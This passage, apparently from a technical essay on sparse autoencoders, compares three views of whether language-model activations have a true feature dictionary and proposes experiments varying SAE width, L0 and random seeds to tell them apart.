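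These tests cover concepts that exclude one another, not sums of several active features, and the only language test used a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar. Still, the tests show why two designs can extract different concepts from the same activations, so disagreement between designs is not evidence against a true dictionary. Agreement between SAEs of the same design may likewise reflect the encoder.

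### A dictionary of chosen size

On a middle view, the dictionary is a useful approximation whose size depends on the task. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying SAEs of several widths and using whichever works best. For GPT-2 small, going from 768 to 98,304 latents reduced the squared reconstruction error from 2.72 to 1.14 and raised the share of the model's predictive performance that was preserved from 91.5% to 98.0%. The small SAE may still be good enough for finding broad topics.

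On this view, m and k are settings with no true values. Recovery theorems could still show that a method gives stable results, but not that it has found the model's own units. The view is hard to refute because an approximation can be useful whether or not a true dictionary exists.

The most informative observation would be whether the dictionary stops growing. Suppose we train ever wider SAEs without an L1 penalty, with L0 at least as large as k, and with several random seeds and datasets. The three views predict different results:

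| View | As the SAE gets wider | Across seeds and datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Finite true dictionary | error stops falling at a definite number of latents | the same directions return |
| Curved features | new latents keep appearing between old ones, or growth stops once the latents span the curve | the same subspaces return, but directions within them differ |
| Useful approximation | no width stands out, and the best one depends on the task | common directions return, finer ones vary |

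Existing experiments don't reach this point. The error of the GPT-2 SAEs was still falling at 98,304 latents, but their L0 stayed near 44. Peng and colleagues raised L0 along with width, but their larger SAEs were still adding rare latents. If feature frequencies have a long tail, even a finite dictionary may contain more features than any practical SAE could learn.

A smaller version of the test would use text with few sources of variation, such as sentences that differ only in a temperature. If the model represents temperatures with atoms for digits and units, the SAE should need only a few latents, and every run should find the same ones. If it represents them along a curve, wider SAEs should either keep dividing the curve or learn directions that change from run to run.
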